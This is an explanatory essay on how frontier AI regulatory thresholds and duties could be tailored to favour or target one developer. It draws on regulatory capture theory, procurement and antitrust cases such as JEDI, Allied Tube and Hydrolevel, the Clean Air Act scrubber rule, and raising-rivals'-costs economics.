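# Preventing frontier AI rules from being written around one company

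## What frontier AI thresholds are and how one company could shape them

A frontier AI threshold is a line in a law or regulation that separates the most powerful AI models, and the companies that build them, from all others. Companies above the line have extra duties, such as assessing their models for dangerous abilities, publishing safety plans or letting outsiders test the models. The European Union's AI Act has one, and several appear in US bills, statutes and an executive order. Few companies build models that powerful, so a small change of wording can decide whether a rule covers a particular company and whether that company has to change its practices. The 2026 US dispute over these rules mostly concerns Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which make the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Muse models.

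### The four parts of a rule

A frontier AI rule has to specify which companies it covers, what they must do, who checks compliance, and who may change the threshold later.

The coverage threshold, measured in compute, revenue or spending, determines which developers the rule applies to. In American texts, the basic category is the frontier developer, a company that has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold. Some statutes add tiers for "large" or "very large" frontier developers.

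A duty can be a performance requirement, which sets the result and lets the developer choose the method, or a design requirement, which prescribes the method. Some duties apply to every frontier developer, while others take effect only at a capability threshold, which is a measured level of what a model can do, or at a harm trigger, which is an amount of expected harm such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

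A government office may do the checking, or an independent evaluator, which is an outside body that assesses the developer or its models. Anyone who tests a model needs a test harness, meaning the software, tools and scoring rules used to run and score it. The legislature can keep the power to change the threshold or give it to an agency, which can usually act faster.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the European Commission can also designate a model as posing this risk, based on criteria including its size, test results and number of users, and can amend the compute threshold as the technology changes. Any such threshold will misclassify some companies. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin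 Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise drafters to start from the outcome they want.

### Training compute

Most of these lines count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, for instance a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. The usual estimate is:

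training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is an approximation. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens this gives:

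6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold. The American threshold appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded, and in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. To reach 10^26, the developer would need to train a model of this size on about 42 trillion tokens. The company in the example therefore has extra duties under the EU rule but none under a 10^26 rule, and a drafter could change whether a rule covers the company by changing the threshold by a factor of three.

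How developers must count training compute can matter as much as the threshold itself. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. Suppose a model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token. Training it on the same 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line. If a careless drafter used total parameters in the rule's formula, the result would be 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, above both lines.

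Compute is a useful basis for a threshold because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can verify it, and it is hard to manipulate. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs, so a threshold that treats developers alike today may unintentionally favour the most efficient one in two years.

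### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means steering a rule, or the body that makes or enforces it, away from the public purpose and towards a regulated interest. The modern theory starts with the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he did not use the phrase in that article. Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political influence will often prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because new entrants would share the subsidy, whereas a licensing rule keeps them out.

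One of Stigler's cases is the limits that American states put on the size and weight of trucks. Every state had them by the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway. Road damage cannot explain that difference. Stigler also compared the limits on four-wheel trucks in 48 states. He found higher limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, which meant that trucks threatened the railways less. An extra 100 miles of average haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. Across the country, then, the limits tracked both a legitimate concern for the roads and a competitor's interest, and a compute threshold could easily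 do the same.

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the economic research that followed and gave more attention to the means of influence, including private information, lobbying with information, coercive pressure and the "revolving door" of staff between agencies and industry. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* credits Dal Bó with defining capture as a process in which regulated firms manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. This definition is a little narrow for frontier AI, because legislators, not regulators, write many of the thresholds.

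Stigler's thesis is too strong as a general law. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to a tradition of inferring capture from the fact that somebody gained. One of their examples is American limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, which the economist Kip Viscusi attributed to the cost of compliance now keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or public support for the limits would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

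They argue that anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, show that the policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where the rule still does net good but less than it could. This distinction matters here because a clause that favours one developer is often a reason to amend the clause and much less often a reason to drop the rule.

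A company can steer a rule through campaign money, the prospect of a later job, or the threat of a lawsuit, and an official who gives in to such pressure may know what the public purpose required. A company can also steer a rule because officials depend on it for information. They may want to protect the public but not know how, because only the regulated firms know what their systems do and what a given safeguard would cost. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, an article about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, argues that capture can arise from this imbalance even among well-meaning officials. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models an extreme case in which an agency can learn about its field only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The model is not evidence about any actual AI office, but an agency in that position would have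 little to write into a standard except the firm's own practice.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a related problem that comes from too much information. American agencies must by law consider everything that participants submit on a proposed rule. In her main example, pollution rules, technical material accumulates until groups with less money drop out, which can happen even if nobody intends to manipulate the process. Limits on gifts and later employment don't help an agency that has only one firm to learn from, and asking firms for more documents, the obvious way to fill gaps in an agency's knowledge, can add to the overload.

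Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, neither kind of information problem counts as capture unless the firm intended it. Proof of intent matters when accusing a company, but someone reviewing a draft rule can often set it aside, because they can judge whether a clause goes further than its purpose requires without knowing what the firm intended.

### Specification tailoring

Specification tailoring means writing a requirement so that its details match what one firm already does, beyond what the rule's purpose needs. People sometimes assume that a strict rule cannot be a favour to anyone. An invented clause shows why that is wrong:

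> Before releasing a frontier model, a frontier developer shall have at least 40 outside specialists try for 30 consecutive days to obtain usable instructions for a biological weapon. The developer shall record the result on a four-level safety scale and shall not release the model if any attempt succeeds.

The last condition is severe, since a single success blocks the release. Suppose Developer A already runs exactly this test, with 40 specialists, 30 days, a four-level scale and the same ban on release, so it can comply without changing anything. Developer B hires 15 specialists for 90 days and uses a three-level scale. B's test takes 1,350 specialist-days, compared with 1,200 for A's, but B still breaks the law the day the clause takes effect.

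A drafter could keep the ban, require 1,200 specialist-days in any arrangement and leave out the scale. Both developers would then comply, and a dangerous model would still be kept off the market. But there may be a good reason for the original figure. If evidence showed that 40 people from different fields find routes to a weapon that 15 people miss, however long the 15 work, the figure would be justified even though it matches A's practice. The match only gives the reviewer a reason to ask why the figure was chosen.

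Frontier AI is unusually exposed to this problem. A March 2025 list of noteworthy frontier models by Bommasani and colleagues included products from eight companies. Developers created or helped create many of the methods for testing such models, so a drafter looking for an existing method to cite will often find one that belongs to a company the rule will cover. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel writes that the expertise needed to govern these systems sits almost entirely within the regulated companies, and connects this with "thin political markets", in which the few people who understand a subject can turn policy their way. Refusing to consult developers would only produce worse rules. The small number of companies also helps the public in one way, because each is large enough to read a draft closely and complain when it is written around a competitor.

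### Two opposite fears

Some critics fear that a leading developer will write rules its rivals cannot meet. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, and it is the kind of capture that worried Stigler. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the argument to AI. He thinks laws aimed at a specific technology tend to entrench incumbents, because the benefits go to a few organised firms while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. He would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm and contract law. A drafter whose legislature has already decided on a threshold can accept that technology-specific laws tend to entrench incumbents without adopting his preference for general law.

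Other critics fear that the leading developer will write rules too weak to bind itself. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think it fits the plausible cases of capture in recent decades better than entry barriers do. One of their examples involves preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* also worried most about weak or absent regulation.

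The usual fix for an entry barrier is to loosen a requirement, and the usual fix for a weak rule is to tighten it, so a reviewer needs to know which problem a draft has. A draft can have both, as the biological-weapons clause does, because it shuts B out and requires nothing new of A. Lowering the required headcount would help B without adding protection, while raising it to 60 would burden both developers and might not add protection either.

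Carpenter and Moss observe that firms can unite more easily behind less regulation, which saves all of them money, than behind an entry barrier, which hurts some of them. Competitors should therefore protest a clause tailored to one developer, but they may not protest one that is too weak for all of them, so their reactions won't reliably reveal a bad clause.

### What a reviewer has to decide

To judge coverage, the reviewer must decide whether companies just above and just below the threshold differ in the danger the rule addresses. The 400-billion-parameter model is a fair test case. If a model like it could do the harm in question, a threshold of 10^26 exempts its developer for no reason related to the harm. If it could not, a threshold of 10^25 imposes costs on that developer without improving safety, and its larger rivals may welcome that.

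For each number, method and document that a duty specifies, the reviewer has to judge whether the duty would serve its purpose less well without it, and find out which developers already meet that requirement.

A neutral duty can still put some developers at a disadvantage, depending on how compliance is tested. If the only accepted test harness comes from one developer, a competitor's model may fail because the harness doesn't suit it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach that draws on industry expertise and has independent parties verify companies' claims. The reviewer must decide who may evaluate models, which harnesses evaluators may use, and whether a developer can offer an equivalent test.

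A fair threshold may not stay fair, so it also matters who can change it. Under the final text of SB 1047, a state agency could have reset the compute threshold from 2027, but the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required a new statute. If the market price of computing had halved, a $150 million training run would have cost $75 million and fallen outside the law, however much compute it used. Bommasani and colleagues want mechanisms for changing what a threshold measures as well as its value. The reviewer has to decide who should be able to change a threshold, what evidence they must have first, and where that evidence will come from. If one developer supplies all of it, an amendment can tailor a previously neutral rule to that developer.

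## Testing whether a requirement is tailored to one firm

A reviewer can test a draft for specification tailoring with four questions:

1. Does the text match one firm's practice in details that the rule's purpose does not need?
2. Could a rival achieve the purpose another way and still break the rule?
3. Is there a public reason for each detail?
4. Who supplied the wording?

Before asking these questions, the reviewer has to write down the requirement's purpose as a harm to prevent, without borrowing words from the draft. If the purpose of the invented biological-weapons clause were "to have 40 specialists test every model for 30 days", every detail in it would be necessary. The reviewer could instead write that the purpose is to keep off the market any model that can help someone build a biological weapon, and then ask what using 40 specialists and testing for 30 days contribute to that.

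The reviewer compares the draft with what each developer has published about its own practice. If a detail matches one firm's practice, that firm can probably comply with little change, though how much it gains depends on what compliance costs other developers. A match doesn't show that the detail is unnecessary or that the firm asked for it. Matches on arbitrary details are the strongest evidence that the draft borrowed from a firm, because two drafters working separately might both require tests before release but would be unlikely to arrive at the same four-level scale.

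If a rival could achieve a rule's purpose and still break the rule, the text excludes a method the public had no reason to exclude. This is the strongest evidence of tailoring the test can produce, provided the rival supports its claim with more than an assertion, but it doesn't show what anyone intended. A draft may still be tailored even if no alternative is known, since there may be a good method that nobody has tried.

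A reviewer has to check the reason for each detail separately, because a good reason for testing models doesn't justify requiring 40 testers. A good reason for the detail is enough to reject the charge of tailoring. If the drafter can't give one, that doesn't prove the charge, because drafters often copy existing text for convenience.

Who wrote a requirement can explain why it matches one company, but company drafting alone proves little. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends work on standards by people with a commercial interest, as long as the committee is balanced and its members disclose their interests. An official with no ties to a company can also copy its published policy word for word.

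A detail fails the test if it matches one firm's practice, excludes an adequate alternative and has no public reason. Knowing who wrote it should affect how closely the reviewer examines it, but not whether it passes.

### Procurement and trade law

Government buyers have long had this problem, because a specification can describe one vendor's product without naming it. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a US federal agency may include restrictive provisions only as far as its needs require or another law authorises. A vendor that thinks an agency has exceeded this limit can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The agency must then show that the requirement is reasonably necessary, and GAO judges whether its explanation is sound. The vendor need not prove that anyone meant to favour a competitor.

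In 2018, GAO denied one such protest, against the Defense Department's plan to have a single company supply a large cloud computing system called JEDI. Fortune (2018) reported that rivals thought this plan favoured Amazon, which already had large government cloud contracts, including a $600 million one with the CIA. Two members of Congress asked for an investigation because the contract seemed "tailored to a specific contractor", according to FedScoop's *Oracle's JEDI cloud contract protest denied*.

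In *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), GAO rejected Oracle's argument that the terms of the Defense Department's JEDI cloud contract exceeded the department's needs. The terms Oracle challenged included requirements for a federal security certification and an online marketplace. PubKGroup's *DoD's Single-Award Approach for JEDI Cloud Procurement Violated No Regulation or Policy* reports that GAO found the department's explanations for both reasonable and accepted security reasons for choosing a single supplier.

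Oracle then went to court, where the Court of Federal Claims (2019) found one of the entry requirements valid. Oracle admitted that it could not meet this requirement at the time it submitted its proposal, so the court held that no other flaw in the process could have harmed it. Oracle also alleged on appeal that officials with ties to Amazon had corrupted the procurement. In *Oracle America Inc. v. United States* (2020), the Federal Circuit accepted the contracting officer's finding that these conflicts of interest had not affected the procurement's integrity. By then the department had awarded the contract to Microsoft, so the terms had not suited Amazon alone.

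GAO upheld a different protest in *Mythics, Inc.; Oracle America, Inc.* (2020), agreeing with Oracle and Mythics, an Oracle reseller, that the Library of Congress had written unduly restrictive terms for a purchase of cloud services. Oracle had an obvious commercial interest in both disputes but won only one, so a reviewer learns little about a complaint's merit from whether the complainant would profit.

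Someone reviewing an AI rule should be more demanding than these tribunals. PubKGroup notes that the Federal Circuit would not second-guess an agency's assessment of its own needs. That deference makes some sense when an agency is buying something, because it knows its own work and may pay more if it excludes a good vendor. A legislature writing duties for AI developers often has to learn from those developers what is necessary, and the excluded developer bears most of the harm from a mistake.

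Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations, wherever appropriate, on performance instead of "design or descriptive characteristics". For example, a government would require a door to resist fire for 30 minutes, not to be made of oak five centimetres thick. The article is a useful drafting rule but a weak remedy for an AI company, because only governments can bring WTO disputes, the agreement concerns goods, and "wherever appropriate" leaves room for design requirements. A drafter can also set a performance requirement that only one method can meet, as in the American scrubber rule described below.

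### Allied Tube v. Indian Head

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects wiring in buildings, but not plastic. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting with new members who would vote against it. The Supreme Court described these events in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988).

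In the Supreme Court argument recorded in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's lawyer said that Allied had recruited 155 people and that the steel side had 230 votes in all. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the voters' membership, registration and attendance, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Without the steel side's 230 votes, it would have passed by 390 to 164.

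The code named a material, so it matched what the steel companies sold. It favoured a group of firms rather than one, but the four questions apply in the same way. The panel's approval is good evidence that plastic conduit could do the job. There was also a public reason for caution, because burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. That concern could justify keeping plastic out of high-rise buildings, but keeping it out of the code for every building needed a further reason.

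The steel companies stopped someone else from removing the restriction, which they had not written, so a reviewer who asks who supplied the wording should also ask who defeated the alternatives. Their conduct shows that commercial interests decided the vote, but not that the worry about fumes was false.

A jury found Allied liable under antitrust law and awarded $3.8 million before trebling, according to Judge Lumbard's appeals court opinion. Allied had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because a standards process needs safeguards against members with an interest in restraining competition. The Court contrasted this with lobbying a government, where companies are immune from antitrust liability for the trade restrictions they persuade it to adopt. A rival therefore usually can't sue an AI developer for persuading a legislature to copy the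 developer's own practice, so it is more important to catch the problem in the draft.

### ASME v. Hydrolevel

A heating boiler that runs low on water can explode. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted, therefore required a device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel entered the market with a version that included a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

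The Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how McDonnell & Miller responded. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He treated the reply as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the full subcommittee. The reply, on ASME stationery, warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

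The code itself does well on the test, because it specified a result and left the design open. Hardin's interpretation introduced the tailoring by adding that the device had to operate "immediately", as McDonnell & Miller's did. The appeals court recognized that a device with a delay is also safe if the installer puts it high enough. For example, if the water can fall by at most two centimetres a minute, a device that waits 90 seconds still cuts off the fuel in time when mounted three centimetres above the lowest visible part of the gauge. The danger of a late shut-off justified a limit on how low the water could fall, which the code already had.

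Finding out who had supplied the wording took almost four years. ASME investigated in 1974, after a newspaper article about Hydrolevel's difficulties, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. James's role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. A careful engineer, though, could have seen what was wrong with the interpretation on the day ASME sent it.

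In June 1972, ASME issued a correction saying the code did not prohibit time delays as long as the fuel stopped in time. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold everything except its lawsuit for salvage value. The Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its officials had done with its apparent authority. Someone reviewing AI rules should therefore apply the test to an agency's guidance and letters of interpretation as well as to the statute, before companies start showing those documents to customers.

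### The scrubber rule

Coal-fired power plants release sulfur dioxide, which contributes to respiratory illness. A plant can reduce its emissions by burning low-sulfur coal or by installing a scrubber, which sprays a chemical into the exhaust to absorb the gas. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, which a plant could meet by burning low-sulfur coal, without installing a scrubber.

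In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a percentage reduction as well, measured against the emissions from burning untreated fuel. EPA's 1979 rule kept the ceiling of 1.2 pounds and required plants to remove 90% of the sulfur dioxide, or at least 70% if emissions were then below 0.6 pounds. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (D.C. Circuit, 1981), nobody disputed that plants needed a scrubber to meet the 70% minimum with the technology of the time.

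Suppose one plant burns coal that would release 11 pounds untreated. It removes 90%, so it emits 1.1 pounds and complies. A second plant has no scrubber and burns coal that releases 1.0 pound. It emits less than the first plant but breaks the rule. The 1979 rule was a performance requirement in form, but it measured each plant against its own fuel, so a plant could not comply by burning clean fuel alone.

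Ackerman and Hassler (1981), in *Clean coal/dirty air*, called the outcome a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers". A plant that has to buy a scrubber anyway has less reason to pay for low-sulfur coal from far away, so nearby high-sulfur mines can keep its business. A 1984 Cato Institute article similarly called the 1977 requirement regional protectionism and said it won the support of coal-producing states in Appalachia and the Midwest.

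*Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (Smith and Randle, 1981) objected that an earlier article by Ackerman and Hassler mostly analysed a stricter 1978 proposal rather than the final rule. Smith worked at EPA and Randle had previously worked there, but both wrote in a private capacity. EPA projected that under the final rule, national emissions in 1995 would be 14% lower than under the 1971 rule, with reductions in every region. The Midwestern reduction depended on a newer, cheaper type of scrubber staying cheap, which Smith and Randle thought realistic.

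They also pointed out that the final rule did not require any particular technology. Its wording didn't, but the 70% minimum had the same effect, so this doesn't answer the charge. Doing better than the 1971 rule also doesn't show that the percentage requirement was necessary. A better comparison is with a lower emissions ceiling for every plant, one of the alternatives Ackerman and Hassler preferred. In a footnote, Smith and Randle report that this would have cost almost the same as the final rule, and that the difference in emissions was within the model's margin of error. On those figures, there was little reason to choose the percentage requirement for the sake of clean air alone.

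But Congress had other purposes too. The parties to the lawsuit agreed that the standards were meant to make new plants burn high-sulfur coal where practical. This would free low-sulfur coal for older plants, whose emissions were harder to control. The standards were also supposed to encourage better technology and to avoid giving any state an advantage in attracting industry. The 70% minimum has a public reason when all of these aims are considered. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as the purpose, and a reviewer should state which purpose each detail depends on, especially when one purpose is to keep a particular product in use.

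The record of who influenced the rule is suspicious but not conclusive. A conference committee added the percentage requirement, which neither house had included in the bill it passed. After the comment period on EPA's rule had closed, the National Coal Association gave the agency new data on coal reserves, and Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia met EPA's head to raise concerns about the effect on coal. The Environmental Defense Fund alleged that a coal-industry "blitz" had led EPA to drop a lower ceiling. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. It noted that the Fund had been able to challenge the association's data, which came within five percentage points of EPA's own analysis, and it found no persuasive evidence that Byrd had used improper pressure. The court ruled only on whether EPA had acted lawfully, so its decision doesn't settle whether Congress had chosen the fairest way to clean the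 air.

### If only one practice has been tried

The main objection to the test is that a drafter may have copied the leading developer's practice because nobody has tried anything else. This will often be true of frontier AI, and waiting for a second method could leave a serious danger unregulated for years.

The objection succeeds if evidence supports the particular detail, not just the practice as a whole. A comparison with smaller teams could justify the 40 specialists in the invented clause. But if Developer A is the only company that has run such tests, and has only ever used 40 people, its experience shows at most that 40 are enough, not that 15 are too few. The drafter then has grounds to accept A's method but not to reject everyone else's, and can let other developers prove that theirs work as well.

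If firms may use a different method, a regulator may wrongly approve a weak substitute. When a mistake could be catastrophic and nobody yet knows how to compare the methods, requiring the one tested method may be the better choice for a while. The drafter should then record that reason and set a date for reviewing the requirement, or it may stay in force after people have learned how to compare the methods.

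EPA faced a version of this problem in 1979. Wet scrubbers were established and could remove 90% of the sulfur dioxide. Dry scrubbers were newer and were expected to cost less, and EPA chose the 70% minimum for low-sulfur coal partly so that they could develop. By 1981, according to Smith and Randle, utilities were building three full-scale plants with dry scrubbers. So a drafter can leave room for a method with a short record. Concern about a short record would not have justified excluding low-sulfur coal, though, since plants could already use it to meet the 1971 limit. An EPA study (2017) describes how suppliers of low-sulfur coal and makers of control equipment competed after Congress amended the Act again in 1990.

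### Rules aimed at one firm

A drafter can also fit a rule to a firm to hurt it, as James and Hardin did when they turned a question about time delays against Hydrolevel. In these cases, the reviewer looks for details that describe the target rather than the danger. Suppose a bill is meant to stop the spread of instructions for biological weapons, but it covers only companies that own a social network and release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Releasing the parameters is relevant because the developer can't take them back, but owning a social network is relevant only if the drafter can explain how it adds to the danger. If only Developer C does both, the social network condition singles it out.

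The reviewer can check this by looking for another company that creates the same danger but is not covered by the rule. If Developer D releases an equally capable open-weight model and has no social network, the bill exempts it for no good reason, and the drafter should remove the social network condition. If no such company exists, covering only C may be fair, because C may be the only company creating the danger. A company's complaint that it alone fails a requirement does not prove that the requirement was tailored. Oracle could not meet the JEDI entry requirement, but the courts still found that the Defense Department needed it.

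## Working out who gains and who pays

A company that already complies with a rule gains little from it if its competitors can comply just as cheaply. To judge how much a clause favours one developer, a reviewer has to estimate what the clause would cost each company and how each would respond.

Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains from a rule that costs its competitors more than it costs the firm. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its competitors' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and it can gain even if no competitor leaves the market, because competitors with higher costs produce less and the price rises. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors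 and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

### When a firm gains from a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small competitors, which accept that price and decide how much to sell. The dominant firm's profit is:

profit = (price − average cost) × quantity

Suppose a rule raises costs for everyone. The small firms now offer less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell its original quantity at a higher price. If it does, then:

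change in profit = (rise in price − rise in its average cost) × original quantity

The dominant firm therefore gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost does. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the firm may earn more by changing its output.

The size of the price rise depends on how the competitors and customers react. For a small change in costs, with the dominant firm's output held fixed, Salop and Scheffman's model gives:

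rise in price = rise in competitors' marginal cost × (s × E) ÷ (s × E + D)

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and s is the competitors' combined market share. When the price rises by 1%, competitors expand their output by E% and customers cut their purchases by D%.

For example, suppose competitors hold 40% of a market, E is 2 and D is 1. The fraction is then 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44, so a rule that adds $2.25 per subscription to the competitors' costs raises the price by about $1. Suppose also that the dominant firm sells 100 million subscriptions both before and after the rule. Before the rule, it charged $20 for each, at an average cost of $12, and earned $800 million. If the rule adds 50 cents to its average cost, it earns $8.50 on each subscription, or $850 million in total, after spending $50 million on compliance. If the rule instead adds $1.50, its profit falls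 to $750 million. If customers would all leave at the slightest price increase, the price could not rise and the firm would gain nothing.

A fee for a safety assessment fits this model poorly, because it is the same whether a developer has one million customers or 100 million. Such a fixed cost gives a competitor no direct reason to charge more or serve fewer people. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can still profit from raising fixed costs if this drives a competitor out or keeps one from entering, and the extra profit from having one fewer competitor exceeds the firm's own extra cost. That can happen even if the firm's fixed costs rise by at least as much as its competitors' do, so charging every developer the same fee doesn't make a rule neutral.

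### An invented example with two developers

Suppose a rule requires three outside assessments a year, at $6 million each. Firm A has $20 billion in annual revenue and already commissions two, so it pays an extra $6 million, or 0.03% of its revenue. Firm B has $600 million in annual revenue and commissions none, so it pays an extra $18 million, or 3% of its revenue, which is 100 times the share that A pays.

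Changing the frequency, which is in dispute in Massachusetts, gives these figures:

| Assessments per year | Extra cost to A | Extra cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $6 million (1%) |
| 2 | $0 | $12 million (2%) |
| 3 | $6 million (0.03%) | $18 million (3%) |
| 4 | $12 million (0.06%) | $24 million (4%) |

A already does two assessments, so a rule requiring two would cost it nothing extra. Requiring a third would cost each firm another $6 million, which is 33 times as large a share of B's revenue as of A's. A can truthfully say that a three-assessment rule would make it spend more, but that is weak evidence of whether the rule favours A.

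Whether A profits depends on what B does. If B stays in the market and keeps its prices, A is $6 million worse off. If B closes, A comes out ahead once it earns more than $6 million in extra profit, which is only 1% of B's former revenue. B is unlikely to close if it has a 10% profit margin, since its profit would fall from $60 million to $42 million a year. With a 2% margin, B would go from earning $12 million to losing $6 million a year. The reviewer therefore needs to know B's profit and its access to investors' money as well as its revenue.

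Now suppose the drafter exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue. Nothing changes for A or B, but a start-up with $30 million in revenue would pay nothing instead of spending 60% of its revenue on assessments. Raising the exemption to $700 million would also exempt B, leaving A as the only one of the three that pays.

### What an assessment costs

The $6 million figure is invented, and the published figures are rough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit and estimates their cost "with very high uncertainty". An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the next level takes months, includes repeating some of the developer's own tests, and might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels need continuous access to the company and could cost several million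 dollars a year. Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work but may also benefit from demand for it.

If each assessment in the example cost $600,000, the three-assessment rule would cost B $1.8 million a year (0.3% of its revenue) and A $600,000 (0.003%). B's burden would still be 100 times A's as a share of revenue, but it would be much less likely to put B out of business.

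Besides the auditor, a developer has to pay for management time, staff interviews and legal work to protect confidential documents, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They note that some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, which could make reviews too expensive for smaller companies. A company can reduce the cost by ordering a simpler review or appointing one person to deal with the reviewers.

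Cost estimates for other kinds of AI regulation are a poor guide to what frontier rules would cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures for the EU's AI Act of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance and up to 17% added to development costs. That percentage can't be carried over to frontier developers, because 17% of a $1 billion development budget would be $170 million, more than 280 times the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for a basic audit.

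None of these estimates is reliable enough to base a threshold on. A reviewer can get better numbers by asking each developer what fees it has paid, how many staff hours it has used and how long any release was delayed, and by checking which of these would have occurred without the rule.

### Start-ups below the threshold

In May 2026, the Illinois Senate passed SB 315, which would require outside audits only for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Opponents of audit requirements often say that they would crush start-ups. Shaw Local reported that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the bill's audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. But a start-up with $30 million in revenue wouldn't have to hire an auditor, so the claim is wrong about its direct costs.

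A start-up can still pay indirectly, for instance if it builds its product on another company's model and that company raises its prices. In the invented example, A's extra cost is 0.03% of its revenue. If A and B each passed on their full extra cost in proportion to sales, a start-up spending $2 million a year on models would pay $600 more if it bought from A and $60,000 more if it bought from B. Either supplier might not be able to raise its prices this way, because the assessment fee doesn't change the cost of serving a customer and customers can switch. It would be worse for the start-up if B closed and left it with fewer suppliers.

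Large customers may also prefer an audited supplier, even if the law doesn't require an audit. There is some evidence of this kind of behaviour under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that regulators began to enforce in May 2018. Websites hire vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement, and the GDPR can make a website jointly responsible for what a vendor does with personal data.

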